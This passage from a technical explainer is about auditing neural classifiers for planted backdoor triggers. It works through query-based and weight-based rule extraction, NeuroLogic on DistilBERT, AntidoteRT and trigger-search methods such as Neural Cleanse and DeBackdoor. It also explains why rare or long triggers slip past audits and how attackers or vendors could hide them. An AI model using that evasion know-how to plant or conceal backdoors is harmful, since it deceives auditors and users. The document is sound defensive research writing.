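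Now suppose the trigger consists of 20 specific values of true-or-false features, and each query sets every feature by a coin toss. Then p is 1/2^20, or about one in a million, and the auditor needs about 3.1 million queries. A sample of 1,000 queries, TREPAN's minimum in the experiments, has a 0.1% chance of containing the trigger.

One triggered query is rarely enough, because a tree-fitting program treats a single odd answer among hundreds as noise. If each query has probability p of containing the trigger, the auditor needs about 16/p queries for a 95% chance of at least ten triggered ones, or 1,600 queries if p is 1%. Some of the triggered queries will also be uninformative, because the network would have given the target label without the trigger.

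A statistical guarantee of high fidelity has the same gap. Suppose that the auditor considers T possible trees and keeps one that agrees with the network on all n random queries. Any particular tree that disagrees with the network on more than a share ε of inputs passes this test with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. The probability that at least one such tree passes is therefore at most T · (1 − ε)^n, and this is no more than δ if

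n ≥ (1/ε) · ln(T/δ).

With a billion possible trees, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, about 2,400 queries are enough for the auditor to be 95% confident that the tree's fidelity is at least 99%. As before, a tree with 99% fidelity can still disagree with the network on every query containing a trigger, if the trigger appears in 1% of queries. Reducing ε to one in a million would take 24 million queries. Even then, the guarantee only covers inputs drawn in the same way as the queries, so it doesn't cover a trigger that the auditor's program never generates.

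Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) built a method similar to TREPAN around a guarantee of this kind in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). They applied it to language models that fill in "he" or "she" in sentences about a person's birth and occupation, and the most common rule they extracted was that a nurse is female. They set ε to 0.2, which allows a tree to be wrong on up to a fifth of the sentences. Their largest samples had 546 queries, but their template allows only 360 different sentences, so testing every sentence would have taken fewer queries and left none untested.

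### Choosing better queries

An auditor can improve the chance of finding a trigger by choosing queries designed to look for one. The table compares four ways of doing this for a detector with 40 features, each with 50 possible values. The figures for sweeps and pairs are for a single starting input, but the auditor should try several, since a trigger may work on only some inputs.

| Queries | Number needed | Triggers out of reach |
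|---|---|---|
| Rows of the suspect training data, if 1% contain the trigger | 299 for a 95% chance of one triggered row | Any trigger missing from the data |
| Every value of one feature at a time | 2,000 | Triggers that need two or more values together |
| 100 inputs on each side of every test in a tree with 15 tests | 3,000 | Triggers far from the tree's boundaries |
| Every pair of values of two features | About 2 million | Triggers that need three or more values together |

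Suspect training data is by far the best source of queries if the auditor can get it. It already contains the attacker's trigger, and a long trigger is as easy to find there as a short one. However, the auditor must use whole rows as queries, not draw each feature separately, as TREPAN does at the top of its tree. Suppose that 1% of the rows contain a trigger of 20 true-or-false values, and that in the other rows each value is equally likely to be true or false. Each trigger value then appears in 50.5% of all rows. Drawing every feature separately will produce the full trigger with probability 0.505^20, or about one in 860,000, which is almost as bad as tossing coins. A vendor who knows about the backdoor can also remove the poisoned rows before handing over the data.

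Sweeping one feature at a time needs no training data. The auditor starts with an input that the network classifies as malicious, changes one feature through all its values, including some that normal data never contains, and checks whether the output suddenly switches to "benign". A sweep would suit the traffic detector that Høyheim and colleagues poisoned, since its trigger was an unusual "time to live" and that field can only hold 256 values. For features with a wider range, a sweep in large steps could miss the trigger. Unusual values may also produce strange outputs from a clean network, so a sudden switch is a reason to investigate but does not prove there is a backdoor.

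Sweeps reveal more if the model returns scores as well as labels. In the small network, changing t from 0 to 1 lowers the score by 3 regardless of the warning signs, so the auditor would notice t even when starting from a benign input.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested how well queries alone can uncover planted flaws. They trained models to predict the outcomes of stroke patients and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as a sudden jump in risk at a certain age. A script that varied one feature at a time and searched for unusual groups of patients found all 24. The language model GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models and do calculations, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs.

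These flaws were much easier to come across than a typical trigger. All but one changed the predictions for at least 6% of patients. The models also returned scores. The exception affected 1% of patients, but it reversed the effect of being unconscious, which the script checked by name. The script's search for unusual groups ignored any with less than 2% or more than 50% of patients. GPT-6 Astra also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of its 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed their test, mostly because the effect was real but very small. In nearly every successful run, though, it listed the planted flaw first.

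Queries near the boundaries of existing rules can correct a rule that almost matches the trigger. If a tree contains the test "above 65", queries at 64, 65, 66 and 67 will show exactly where the answer changes. These queries are unlikely to find a trigger that the tree has missed altogether, because such a trigger may lie deep inside a region where every other input gets the same answer.

Khouna and colleagues use boundary queries to copy decision trees and random forests, which are collections of trees that vote. They assume ideal conditions, in which each query returns the nearest input that gets a different answer. Their method first queries the centre of the input space and divides the space at the boundary this reveals. It then repeats this in each part until no part contains two different answers.

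The method can stop at any time and return a provisional tree, whose fidelity rises with the number of queries. On a dataset with five features, it made exact copies of forests of 5 to 100 trees, using 74 to 148 queries on average. Two older methods had 3,000 queries each and reached a fidelity of 98% to 100%, with no proof that the copies were exact. In the worst case, the new method can need on the order of s^k queries for a model with s thresholds on each of k features, or nearly 10 million for five thresholds on each of ten features.

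The guarantee of an exact copy does not extend to neural networks. It requires every boundary to be a threshold on a single feature, but a neural network's boundaries usually run at an angle because each neuron adds up several weighted inputs. Finding the nearest input with a different answer is also much harder than getting a label. Khouna and colleagues found such inputs with an optimisation program that uses the model's structure, which an auditor with only query access cannot see. Exact comparison is difficult even for tree models whose structure is fully known. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), deciding whether a single tree always gives the same answer as a forest is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

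Testing pairs of values is worthwhile mainly for features with many possible values. If every feature is true or false and each query sets them by coin toss, a quarter of queries contain any given pair of values, and an eighth contain any given three. Random queries will therefore soon contain a short trigger, as long as the auditor does not require realistic inputs.

Longer triggers are practical to find only if the network also responds to imperfect versions of them. If a network gives the attacker's answer when at least 16 of the 20 trigger values are present, about 0.6% of coin-toss queries set off the backdoor. Roughly 500 queries then give a 95% chance of seeing it, instead of the 3.1 million needed when all 20 values must match. Hwang and Seok (2026) note in *What Response Marginals Miss* that patterns other than the planted trigger can often activate a backdoor, but that some attackers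 deliberately train the network to ignore near misses.

Hwang and Seok also prove a limit for the case where near misses don't activate the backdoor. Suppose an auditor knows the target label and has a list of H possible triggers, exactly one of which works. If each query only reveals whether the network gave the target label, the auditor needs H − 1 queries in the worst case, whatever strategy they use. In a network with more than two classes, the other labels can contain clues. With 48 possible triggers, some of the image classifiers Hwang and Seok trained needed only 5 queries, and others needed 15. A detector that answers only "malicious" or "benign" gives no clues of this kind. For a trigger of 20 true-or-false values, even an auditor who knows which 20 features to test may need 1,048,575 queries.

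## Extracting rules from neurons and weights

An auditor who has a network's weights can work out how it would behave on inputs that nobody has supplied. Take the small intrusion detector, which flags an input when h1 − 3·h2 − 0.5 is positive, with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 1) and h2 = ReLU(t). Its inputs can only be 0 or 1, so three steps turn it into a rule:

1. **Describe each hidden neuron.** h1 can be 0, 1 or 2, and it is at least 1 exactly when at least two warning signs are present. h2 equals t.
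2. **Find the combinations that raise the flag.** If h2 = 0, the score is positive whenever h1 is at least 1. If h2 = 1, h1 would have to exceed 3.5, which is impossible.
3. **Replace the neurons with inputs.** The network flags an input if at least two of x1, x2 and x3 are 1 and t is 0.

So the network never flags an input with t = 1. The auditor has found the trigger without using any data. TREPAN could not have found it from clean data.

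### The search inside one neuron

Towell and Shavlik described a general version of this search. They assumed that every neuron's activation is near 1 (on) or near 0 (off). Each link into a neuron then delivers either its full weight or nothing, and the neuron turns on when the total exceeds a threshold. Their SUBSET algorithm looks for sets of positive links whose weights together exceed the threshold. For each set, it then looks for negative links strong enough to cancel it.

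The small network's output neuron has a threshold of 0.5. The link from h1 has a weight of 1, so h1 alone can exceed the threshold, and the link from h2 has a weight of −3, which cancels h1's contribution. This gives the rule "if h1 is on and h2 is off, then malicious". ReLU activations can be well above 1, so the auditor also has to check the case h1 = 2. The input from h1 then exceeds the threshold by 1.5, and h2 still cancels it.

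A complete search is impractical for neurons with many links because it has to consider every subset of those links. Each additional link doubles the number of subsets, so k links have 2^k subsets. At a million subsets a second, searching a neuron with 20 links takes about a second, one with 40 nearly two weeks, and one with 60 about 36,000 years. In a simple digit classifier, a neuron in the first hidden layer can have 784 links, one for each pixel.

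Practical programs therefore stop early. Some limit the number of conditions in a rule, but a program limited to ten conditions could not describe a neuron that turns on only when all 20 values of a trigger are present. SUBSET limits the number of rules instead. With Towell and Shavlik's settings, it found about 300 rules for each of their two molecular biology problems.

Their main algorithm, MofN, saves work by treating links with similar weights as interchangeable. It sorts a neuron's links into groups, gives every link in a group the group's average weight, removes groups that make no difference, adjusts the thresholds and writes what remains as an M-of-N rule. Such a rule can be much shorter than the equivalent set of conjunctions. For example, "at least 10 of these 20 conditions" would take 184,756 conjunctions to write out.

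MofN removes groups in two ways, and the second can hide a backdoor from an auditor. The first removes a group if the weights show that it can never decide whether the neuron is on, which is safe. The second runs the training examples through the network and removes any group that never affects whether the neuron is on for those examples. If t is 0 in every example, h2 is always off, so MofN deletes its link. The trigger then disappears from the rules, even though the algorithm started from weights that contained it. Skipping the second check would keep the trigger but leave longer rules.

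Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, avoid data altogether. They count the rules of the form "at least n of these m conditions" that a neuron with k inputs might compute, allowing negated conditions, and get

2k · 3^(k−1).

That is 393,660 rules for 10 inputs and over 46 billion for 20. But if the inputs are −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, at most one candidate for each pair of n and m is worth checking. This candidate keeps the m weights with the largest absolute values, makes them equal in size and sets the others to zero. This leaves 30 candidates for 10 inputs and 110 for 20, and the method picks the one closest to the neuron's actual weights.

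A plain rule of this kind cannot express "at least two of x1, x2 and x3, and not t", because t has to outweigh all three warning signs together. Alexander and Mozer's extended form can express it, and still requires checking only 150 candidates for 10 inputs and 1,250 for 20. But the closest candidate is not always a close match. On one DNA problem, their rule classified 87.6% of test examples correctly, compared with 94.2% for the network.

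An auditor may not need the full list of rules to find out whether a few inputs to a neuron can overrule all the others. The auditor can start with the neuron's highest possible score and subtract the sizes of its weights, largest first, until the score can no longer be positive. In the small network, the highest score is 1.5 and h2 alone takes off 3, so h2 can overrule all the other inputs. Sorting 784 weights takes a fraction of a second. But this method works for only one neuron at a time, because an input that lowers one neuron's activation may raise another's.

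### From one layer to many

The number of rules also grows with the depth of the network. Suppose a rule has three conditions on neurons in the last hidden layer, and each condition takes ten rules to describe in terms of the layer before. Combining these in every possible way turns one rule into 1,000, and going back another layer multiplies them again.

*DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) made rule extraction possible for some networks with several hidden layers by fitting decision trees instead of searching the weights. DeepRED runs the training examples through the network and records every neuron's activation. It fits a tree that predicts the output from the last hidden layer. For each test in that tree, such as "h2 > 0.5", it fits another tree that predicts the test's result from the previous layer. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the inputs, then substitutes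 the rules into one another and deletes any that contradict themselves.

In one test, Zilke and colleagues built a network by hand that determines whether an odd number of its eight inputs are 1. DeepRED used 150 of the 256 possible inputs to extract rules that matched the network on all the rest. A decision tree fitted only to inputs and outputs did no better than guessing. DeepRED succeeded because each neuron handled a small part of the problem, and the 150 examples contained every combination that mattered to each part.

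This does not help with a neuron that stays off in all the examples. A tree can learn to predict a condition only if the examples include cases where it is true and cases where it is false. If t is always 0, h2 is always 0, and no tree will include it. DeepRED uses the network's internal neurons, but it loses the advantage of working without triggered data.

DeepRED also needs a lot of memory and time. About 46% of the runs failed because they exceeded 10 gigabytes of memory or 24 hours. An optional first step makes runs more manageable by removing inputs that the network doesn't need for acceptable accuracy. The network never needs the trigger to classify clean data. DeepRED never finished on a digit classifier without this step, so an auditor would get either no rules or rules that probably omit the trigger.

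*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduced ECLAIRE, a method that avoids the multiplication of rules. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE fits a tree that predicts the network's output from that layer. It then takes each rule's whole condition, such as "h1 ≥ 1 and h2 = 0", records whether it is true for each training example, and fits another tree to predict this from the inputs. Because it never splits the condition into parts, it doesn't have to combine separate rules for each part. The final prediction is a majority vote of the rules from all the layers. Running time grows at most in proportion to the number of layers, the number of neurons per layer and the cube of the number of examples.

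The table shows results from their experiments. "Tree on outputs" is a tree fitted only to the network's inputs and outputs, and REM-D is a more efficient version of DeepRED. In the XOR task, the label depends on two of ten numerical inputs. The MAGIC task is to distinguish gamma rays from other cosmic particles in simulated telescope data.

| Method | Fidelity on XOR | Rules for XOR | Fidelity on MAGIC | Rules for MAGIC |
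|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree on outputs | 53% | 1 | 85.4% | 58 |
| DeepRED | 88.1% | 9,150 | 81.0% | 5,143 |
| REM-D | 88.2% | 3,337 | 81.1% | 3,617 |
| ECLAIRE | 91.4% | 87 | 87.4% | 396 |

Looking inside the network helped a lot on XOR, where no single input is useful to a tree. On MAGIC, it improved on the simplest method by two percentage points but produced nearly seven times as many rules.

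Some of these figures depended on settings that would hide a rare trigger. DeepRED and REM-D could finish on MAGIC only by leaving any group of fewer than 700 examples undivided. A trigger in 1% of the 19,020 examples would affect only 190 of them, so a tree could isolate them only near the top, where its groups were still large.

ECLAIRE had a fidelity of 55.7% when recognising 26 letters, compared with 60.3% for a decision tree trained on the network's outputs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that with so many classes, few examples satisfy any one hidden condition, and trees are poor at learning conditions that are nearly always false. Trees would have the same problem learning a condition that detects a rare trigger.

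*CGXplain* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) is closer to what an auditor needs. It starts with rules fitted to the network's inputs and outputs, then uses each hidden layer to predict where those rules are wrong. It translates the resulting conditions into conditions on the inputs and keeps them only if they raise fidelity. For the small network, the starting rule might be "if at least two warning signs, then malicious". The inputs it gets wrong all have h2 = 1, which translates into "t = 1".

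CGXplain also gives the same rules every time for the same network, so another auditor can reproduce them. Its rule sets had over 80% fewer conditions than those of earlier methods that use the network's internals. Part of that reduction comes from a penalty on the number of rules and conditions. Like the penalty in CORELS, it can remove a rare trigger rule. If the data contain no triggered inputs, there are also no trigger-related errors for CGXplain to correct. On a simple XOR task, the hidden layers added no rules because the starting rules were already nearly exact.

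### NeuroLogic

The methods above had to translate rules through the layers or fit rules to every layer. NeuroLogic, described in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), can work with a single layer. Geng and colleagues presented it at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026 as a way to extract rules from transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

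NeuroLogic turns neurons into hidden predicates, which are true-or-false conditions such as "this neuron's activation is at least 0.7". It then builds rules as follows:

1. **Score the neurons.** For each class, NeuroLogic measures how well a threshold on each neuron separates that class from the others. This score is the neuron's purity.
2. **Keep the best.** The k neurons with the highest purity for a class become its hidden predicates.
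3. **Write clauses.** Each example of the class makes some predicates true and others false, and this pattern becomes a conjunction, or clause. If p1 and p2 are true and p3 is false, the clause is "p1 and p2 and not p3". The rule for the class is a list of clauses joined by "or".
4. **Shorten the clauses.** A decision tree fitted to the predicates leaves out those that make no difference. If the examples also include "p1 and p2 and p3", for instance, the two clauses can become "p1 and p2".
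5. **Ground the predicates.** For tables of numbers, NeuroLogic fits an expression or a tree that predicts each predicate from the inputs. For text, it hides one word at a time and records which words switch a predicate.

Let z_j(x) be the activation of neuron j on input x. The purity of neuron j for class c is the highest value, over all thresholds τ, of

(share of inputs in class c with z_j(x) ≥ τ) + (share of other inputs with z_j(x) < τ).

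A neuron that separates the class perfectly scores 2. The lowest possible score is 1, because a threshold below every activation puts all inputs on the same side and gives 1 + 0. A neuron that carries no information about the class scores about 1.

Geng and colleagues compared NeuroLogic with ECLAIRE, CGXplain and C5.0, a program that fits decision trees, on XOR, MAGIC and two breast cancer tasks. On MAGIC, NeuroLogic's 6 clauses had higher fidelity (90.8%) than ECLAIRE's 392, but NeuroLogic's accuracy was the same 84.6% that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had measured for ECLAIRE.

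They also applied NeuroLogic to DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, in a version trained to classify tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. They used the 15 purest neurons for each class. Average purity rose from about 1.1 in the first of the model's six layers to 1.8 in the last, and the accuracy of the rules rose with it:

| Layer | Accuracy of the rules | Clauses for all four emotions |
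|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.92% | 240 |
| 4 | 66.92% | 245 |
| 6 | 80.58% | 114 |

The model was 80.59% accurate, almost the same as the rules from the last layer. Even so, the two could in principle have disagreed on nearly 39% of tweets, if they never got the same tweet wrong.

In the early layers, the main rule for sadness depended mostly on common words such as "the" and "of". In the last layer, it depended on words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression". When Geng and colleagues used the words from NeuroLogic to detect sad tweets, they got an F1 score of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for a standard dictionary of emotional words. (F1 combines the share of sad tweets found with the share of detections that are correct, and 1 is a perfect score.)

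Geng and colleagues rank the words for a predicate by how often hiding a word changes the predicate's value, multiplied by a factor that is larger for rare words. For a word in 10 of 10,000 tweets, this factor is about ten times as large as for a word in half of them. This would help move a rare trigger word to the top of the list, but only if the trigger neuron is among the predicates.

### Would NeuroLogic find a backdoor?

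Geng and colleagues did not test NeuroLogic on backdoored models. The calculation that follows is not theirs, but it uses their purity formula.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0 on every clean input and a positive activation on every triggered one. On clean data it is always 0, so its purity is 1, the same as for an uninformative neuron. Now suppose that a share q of the inputs in the target class contain the trigger and that no inputs in other classes do. With a threshold just above 0, the neuron picks out a share q of the target class and none of the other inputs, so its purity is

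q + 1.

If q is 5%, the trigger neuron scores 1.05, which would be below the average predicate's score even in the first layer of the DistilBERT experiment. To match the fifth-best neuron in that layer, which scored 1.20, the trigger would have to appear in 20% of the target class. In the last layer, where the fifth-best neuron scored 1.83, it would have to appear in 83%.

The value of q depends on the number and size of the classes and the amount of poisoned data. With ten equally large classes and 10% of the data poisoned, all the poisoned examples would go to the target class and make up 53% of it. The trigger neuron would then score 1.53 and might be selected. In a traffic detector where nearly everything is benign and 1% of the data is poisoned, the neuron would score about 1.01.

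These figures apply when the auditor sorts triggered inputs by the network's output or by the attacker's false label. If the auditor sorts them by their correct labels, the triggered inputs fall into the other classes, and the trigger's neuron scores only 1 for the target class.

Using more predicates is not a good solution because the trigger neuron could be almost anywhere in the ranking, and Geng and colleagues found that extra predicates sometimes made the rules less accurate, especially in the early layers. *LogicXGNN* uses a decision tree to choose neurons, but this tree would also skip a neuron whose activation never changes in the data.

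A better solution is to treat suspicious inputs as a separate class. The table shows the effect in the small network, with all combinations of warning signs equally likely and classes based on the network's answers. In the last row, the separate class contains the inputs for which the network's answer differs from that of the rule "if at least two warning signs, then malicious".

| Data | Class | Purity of h1 | Purity of h2 |
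|---|---|---|---|
| t is always 0 | Malicious | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| t is always 0 | Benign | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| t = 1 in 1% of inputs | Malicious | 1.99 | 1.00 |
| t = 1 in 1% of inputs | Benign | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| t = 1 in 1% of inputs | Disagreements | 1.50 | 1.99 |

The disagreements are only 0.5% of the data, but purity compares shares within classes, so a small class counts as much as a large one. The purity of h2 rises from barely above the minimum to almost the maximum. Suspicious inputs can also come from an incident or from the model's errors on a labelled test set. *AntidoteRT* uses such errors in a similar way for images.

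An auditor who has no particular trigger in mind but thinks the data may contain one can keep a separate list of neurons that fire rarely but strongly. For each neuron, the auditor records how many inputs turn it on and how far it then moves the output. In the small network, h2 is on for 1% of inputs and lowers the score by 3, which is twice the highest score that the warning signs can produce. Neurons like this deserve attention whatever their purity. The list would still miss a neuron that responds moderately to ordinary features and very strongly to the trigger, unless the auditor also looks for extreme activations. A hidden predicate doesn't distinguish the moderate response from the strong one, because both exceed its threshold.

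If the data is entirely clean, the auditor has to go back to the weights and look for neurons that never fire on the data but could decide the output if they did. The auditor can calculate the highest possible activation of a first-layer neuron directly from its weights and the range of each input. These estimates become less precise with each later layer, because they may combine activations that no single input can produce together. A large network may also have many harmless neurons that happen to stay off. The search therefore produces only a list of candidates, and for each one the auditor still has to find an input that turns it on.

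## Image classifiers: rules that mark poisoned inputs

Rules about individual pixels are of little use for images. An MNIST digit image has 784 pixels, and a reader would learn almost nothing from a rule such as "if pixel 407 is bright and pixel 512 is dark, then 7", even if it were true. Two related tools instead use rules with conditions on neurons near the output. Prophecy extracts rules for any output behaviour the user chooses, and AntidoteRT uses Prophecy to look for backdoors.

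### Prophecy: rules about neurons that are on or off

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse et al., 2019) introduced the method behind Prophecy. In this method, a ReLU neuron is "on" if its activation is above zero and "off" if it is zero. A rule's condition lists some neurons that must be on and others that must be off, and its conclusion is a statement about the output, such as "the class is 7".

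Prophecy finds such rules by running many inputs through the network and recording which neurons in one layer are on. It then fits a decision tree that predicts the network's output from this record. It keeps only the paths through the tree whose inputs all get the same output, and ranks them by support, the number of inputs that follow each path.

In the paper's example, a small network has two numerical inputs, x1 and x2, and its first two neurons compute ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x1 + x2). For the inputs (0, −1) and (1, −1), the first neuron is on, the second is off and the output is class 1. Prophecy therefore generates the candidate rule "if the first neuron is on and the second is off, then class 1". For (1, 0) and (4, 3), both neurons are on, but only (1, 0) gets class 1. Prophecy discards that path, so no rule covers these two inputs. The remaining rules held on the data but don't fully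 describe the network.

Rules that fix the neurons in every layer from the input onwards often apply to only a few inputs, while rules in a layer very close to the output may add little information beyond the output itself. The method is fast. Fitting the trees took about 45 seconds per layer on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with six hidden layers and 384,221 inputs, and one rule covered 109,417 inputs.

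A newer version of the tool, described in *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025), also allows thresholds, such as "this neuron's activation is at most 5.02". It can extract rules for wrong answers as well as for particular classes. The paper gives two examples of rules for wrong answers, one from a digit classifier and one from CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, which was used to tell cars from trucks. In the table, precision is the share of images satisfying the rule that are misclassified, and recall is the share of all misclassified images that satisfy the rule.

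| Model | Support in training data | Precision on training data | Precision on new images | Recall on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 54 | 100% | 80% | 30% |
| CLIP | 21 | 100% | 36.36% | 8.16% |

Prophecy discards every path with an exception, so its rules always have perfect precision on the training data. For the CLIP rule, there were fewer than 500 images and 263,168 neuron values, so a tree could easily find a few neurons that happened to separate right from wrong answers. An auditor should therefore test any such rule on images that were not used to extract it.

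Ordinary mistakes are also hard to describe with one rule because they have many causes. For example, one digit may be smudged and another written in an unusual style. The mistakes a backdoor produces have a single cause, so they should be easier to describe with one rule.

### AntidoteRT: from wrong answers to the trigger

Usman and colleagues built AntidoteRT on this idea. It starts from a correctly labelled test set that includes some unidentified poisoned images, and has six steps:

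1. Run the images through the network and record the activations in the last dense layer before the output. (In a dense layer, every neuron receives all the activations of the layer before.)
2. Split each predicted label in two, depending on whether the prediction was right. An image that the network calls a 7 becomes either "7, correct" or "7, wrong".
3. Fit a decision tree that predicts these split labels from the activations, and turn its paths into rules.
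4. Among the rules for wrong predictions, pick the one with the most support. Its label is the suspected target label.
5. For each image that satisfies this rule, compute a heatmap of the pixels that most influenced the prediction, and average the heatmaps. The objects in the images differ, but a trigger that is always in the same place will stand out.
6. Cover those pixels with a neutral colour and run the network again.

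The auditor can also screen new images with the rule while the network is in use, treating any image that satisfies it as poisoned.

The small intrusion detector shows how the first four steps work. Its only hidden layer contains h1, which is on when at least two warning signs are present, and h2, which is on when the marker t is 1. The 16 possible inputs fall into four equal groups:

| h1 | h2 | Number of inputs | Network's answer | Split label |
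|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 4 | Benign | Benign, correct |
| On | Off | 4 | Malicious | Malicious, correct |
| Off | On | 4 | Benign | Benign, correct |
| On | On | 4 | Benign | Benign, wrong |

The only rule for wrong predictions is "if h1 and h2 are both on, then the network wrongly answers benign". From this rule, the auditor learns the target label and that h2 overrides h1. Without the split in step 2, the bottom two rows would have the same label, and the tree would produce the simpler rule "if h2 is on, then benign", which is true but doesn't indicate a mistake. The split serves the same purpose as the separate class of suspicious inputs that made h2 stand out in the purity calculation.

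Step 4 relies on the backdoor causing more mistakes towards one label than anything else does. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 clean digits and 50 poisoned ones, and the target label is 7. A network that is 99% accurate on clean digits gets 100 of them wrong. If these errors are spread evenly over the ten labels, about 10 are false 7s, and the backdoor adds nearly 50 more. With only five poisoned digits, the target label might not stand out. No label would stand out if the backdoor moved every class to the next one, turning 1s into 2s and 2s into 3s, because the wrong answers would be spread over all the labels.

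### How well AntidoteRT works

Usman and colleagues tested AntidoteRT on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German road signs). They used two attacks, BadNets, which stamps a fixed patch on the image, and DFST, which changes the style of the whole image, so there is no patch to find. They extracted rules from 1% to 25% of the available poisoned images (50 to 1,250 images for MNIST). The table shows how many poisoned images AntidoteRT then detected.

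| Dataset | Detected with 1% used for extraction | Detected with 25% used for extraction |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54.24% | 86.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.79% | 83.14% |
| GTSRB | 91.79% | 95.43% |

Usman and colleagues compared these results with two well-known defences, STRIP and Neural Cleanse. STRIP blends each incoming image with others and checks whether the network's answer changes. If the answer stays the same whatever the image is blended with, a trigger is probably overriding everything else. Neural Cleanse, described below, searches for a trigger. According to *Rule-Based Runtime Mitigation Against Poison Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), the published version of the AntidoteRT paper, AntidoteRT outperformed both. But with only 1% of the poisoned MNIST images, it was no better than STRIP, which detected 54.31%.

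Going from the smallest to the largest sample of poisoned images raised detection by 32 percentage points on MNIST but by less than four on road signs. An auditor cannot assume that 50 poisoned images will be enough for one network because they were enough for another.

AntidoteRT detected 88.26% of the images poisoned with DFST, but covering the suspicious pixels restored the right answer for only 4.6%. This is unsurprising because the DFST trigger affects the whole image. AntidoteRT's other repair method, which does not change the image, uses the rules for correct predictions to guess the right label. It was right about 20% of the time. A result like this would give an auditor strong evidence that something is wrong and would point to a target label, but it would not show what the trigger looks like.

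### Where the poisoned images come from

The main objection to AntidoteRT is that the auditor must already have some poisoned images, and a buyer who tests a model only on clean images has none. Usman and colleagues reply that people who test models often notice anomalies, even if they can't explain them.

In some audits, the auditor already has images that the network misclassified. After an accident, an investigator may have the camera images that the network misread. A company may have collected complaints from users, or a field test may have produced a cluster of strange errors. Correct labels are also easy to obtain for most images, since a person can see that a stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign. In these cases, AntidoteRT can help the auditor decide whether the errors have a common cause.

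This method is poorly suited to inspecting a model before purchase, when nobody has yet seen it fail. In the published version of the paper, the poisoned images have become "optional", but without them the tree can learn only from ordinary mistakes. The weak rules in the *Prophecy* paper suggest that those mistakes would reveal little. More direct evidence comes from *Neural Cleanse*, in which Wang, Yao and colleagues considered looking for a backdoor by checking whether a network's wrong answers were skewed towards one label. This consistently failed on their backdoored road-sign network.

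### Searching for a trigger with clean images

An auditor without poisoned images can try to construct the trigger, an approach usually called trigger inversion or trigger search. The auditor picks a possible target label, then looks for a single change that makes the network give that label to almost any image. Neural Cleanse (2019) is the classic method.

It represents a trigger by a pattern Δ and a mask m. The pattern gives a colour for every pixel, and the mask says how strongly that colour replaces the original one, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The changed image is

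x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

For each label y, Neural Cleanse looks for the m and Δ that minimise

loss(y, N(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images. The first term is small when the network answers y. In the second, |m| is the sum of all the mask's values, so it grows with the size of the trigger. The weight λ controls the balance between the two, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it so that the trigger worked on more than 99% of the images. The search uses gradients, which show how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss. Computing them requires the network's weights.

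A large enough change will turn any image into a 7, even in a clean network, because it can simply paint a 7 over the original. What gives a backdoor away is that one label needs a much smaller change than the rest. Neural Cleanse tests this by computing an anomaly index for each label:

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 · MAD),

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. A label is suspicious if its trigger is unusually small and its index is above 2. For example, suppose the median size for ten digits is 60 pixels, the MAD is 8, and the label 7 needs only 12 pixels. Its index is 48/11.9, or about 4.

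Wang and colleagues tried this on six backdoored image classifiers and their clean counterparts. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. But in a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, the method also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor. The test cannot work for a network with two classes, because two trigger sizes are always equally far from their median. Both labels get an index of 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however small one of the triggers is.

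The triggers that Neural Cleanse found worked on more than 97.5% of images, but they did not always look like the attacker's. On MNIST, the attacker's trigger was a white square of 16 pixels, and the reconstructed trigger was in the same place with a size of 12. In one face-recognition model, the attacker's trigger was a square of 3,481 pixels, but the reconstructed one had a size of about 311 and was in a different part of the image. An auditor can therefore use a reconstructed trigger to show that a model has a dangerous weakness, but not to identify exactly what the attacker planted.

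### Trigger search without the weights

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) showed that trigger search can also work from the network's outputs alone. The method needs a few clean images, the network's probability for each class and a list of general trigger types. These types include patches, patterns blended into the whole image, colour filters and slight warping.

The obvious quantity to maximise is the attack success rate, but it provides little guidance during a search. A slightly better trigger usually changes no labels, so the rate stays the same. DeBackdoor uses a smoother version. For each image, let δ be the probability of the target label minus the highest probability of any other label. The score is the average over all images of

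1 / (1 + e^(−λδ)).

Suppose λ is 10. If an image with the trigger gets a probability of 0.30 for the target label and 0.50 for the true one, δ is −0.20 and the image contributes 0.12. If a change to the trigger moves these probabilities to 0.40 and 0.45, the contribution rises to 0.38. The network still predicts the true label, but the search can use the increase as a sign of progress.

DeBackdoor starts with a random trigger and makes small random changes to it, such as altering a pixel or moving the patch. It keeps changes that raise the score. Early on, it also keeps many that lower the score, so it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre trigger. It repeats the search for every possible target label.

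Popovic and colleagues tested this method on the 2,000 clean and backdoored models of the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, and it outperformed all 39 entries. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 1 on all four datasets for blended triggers, and 1 on three of them for patches, with 0.9 on MNIST.

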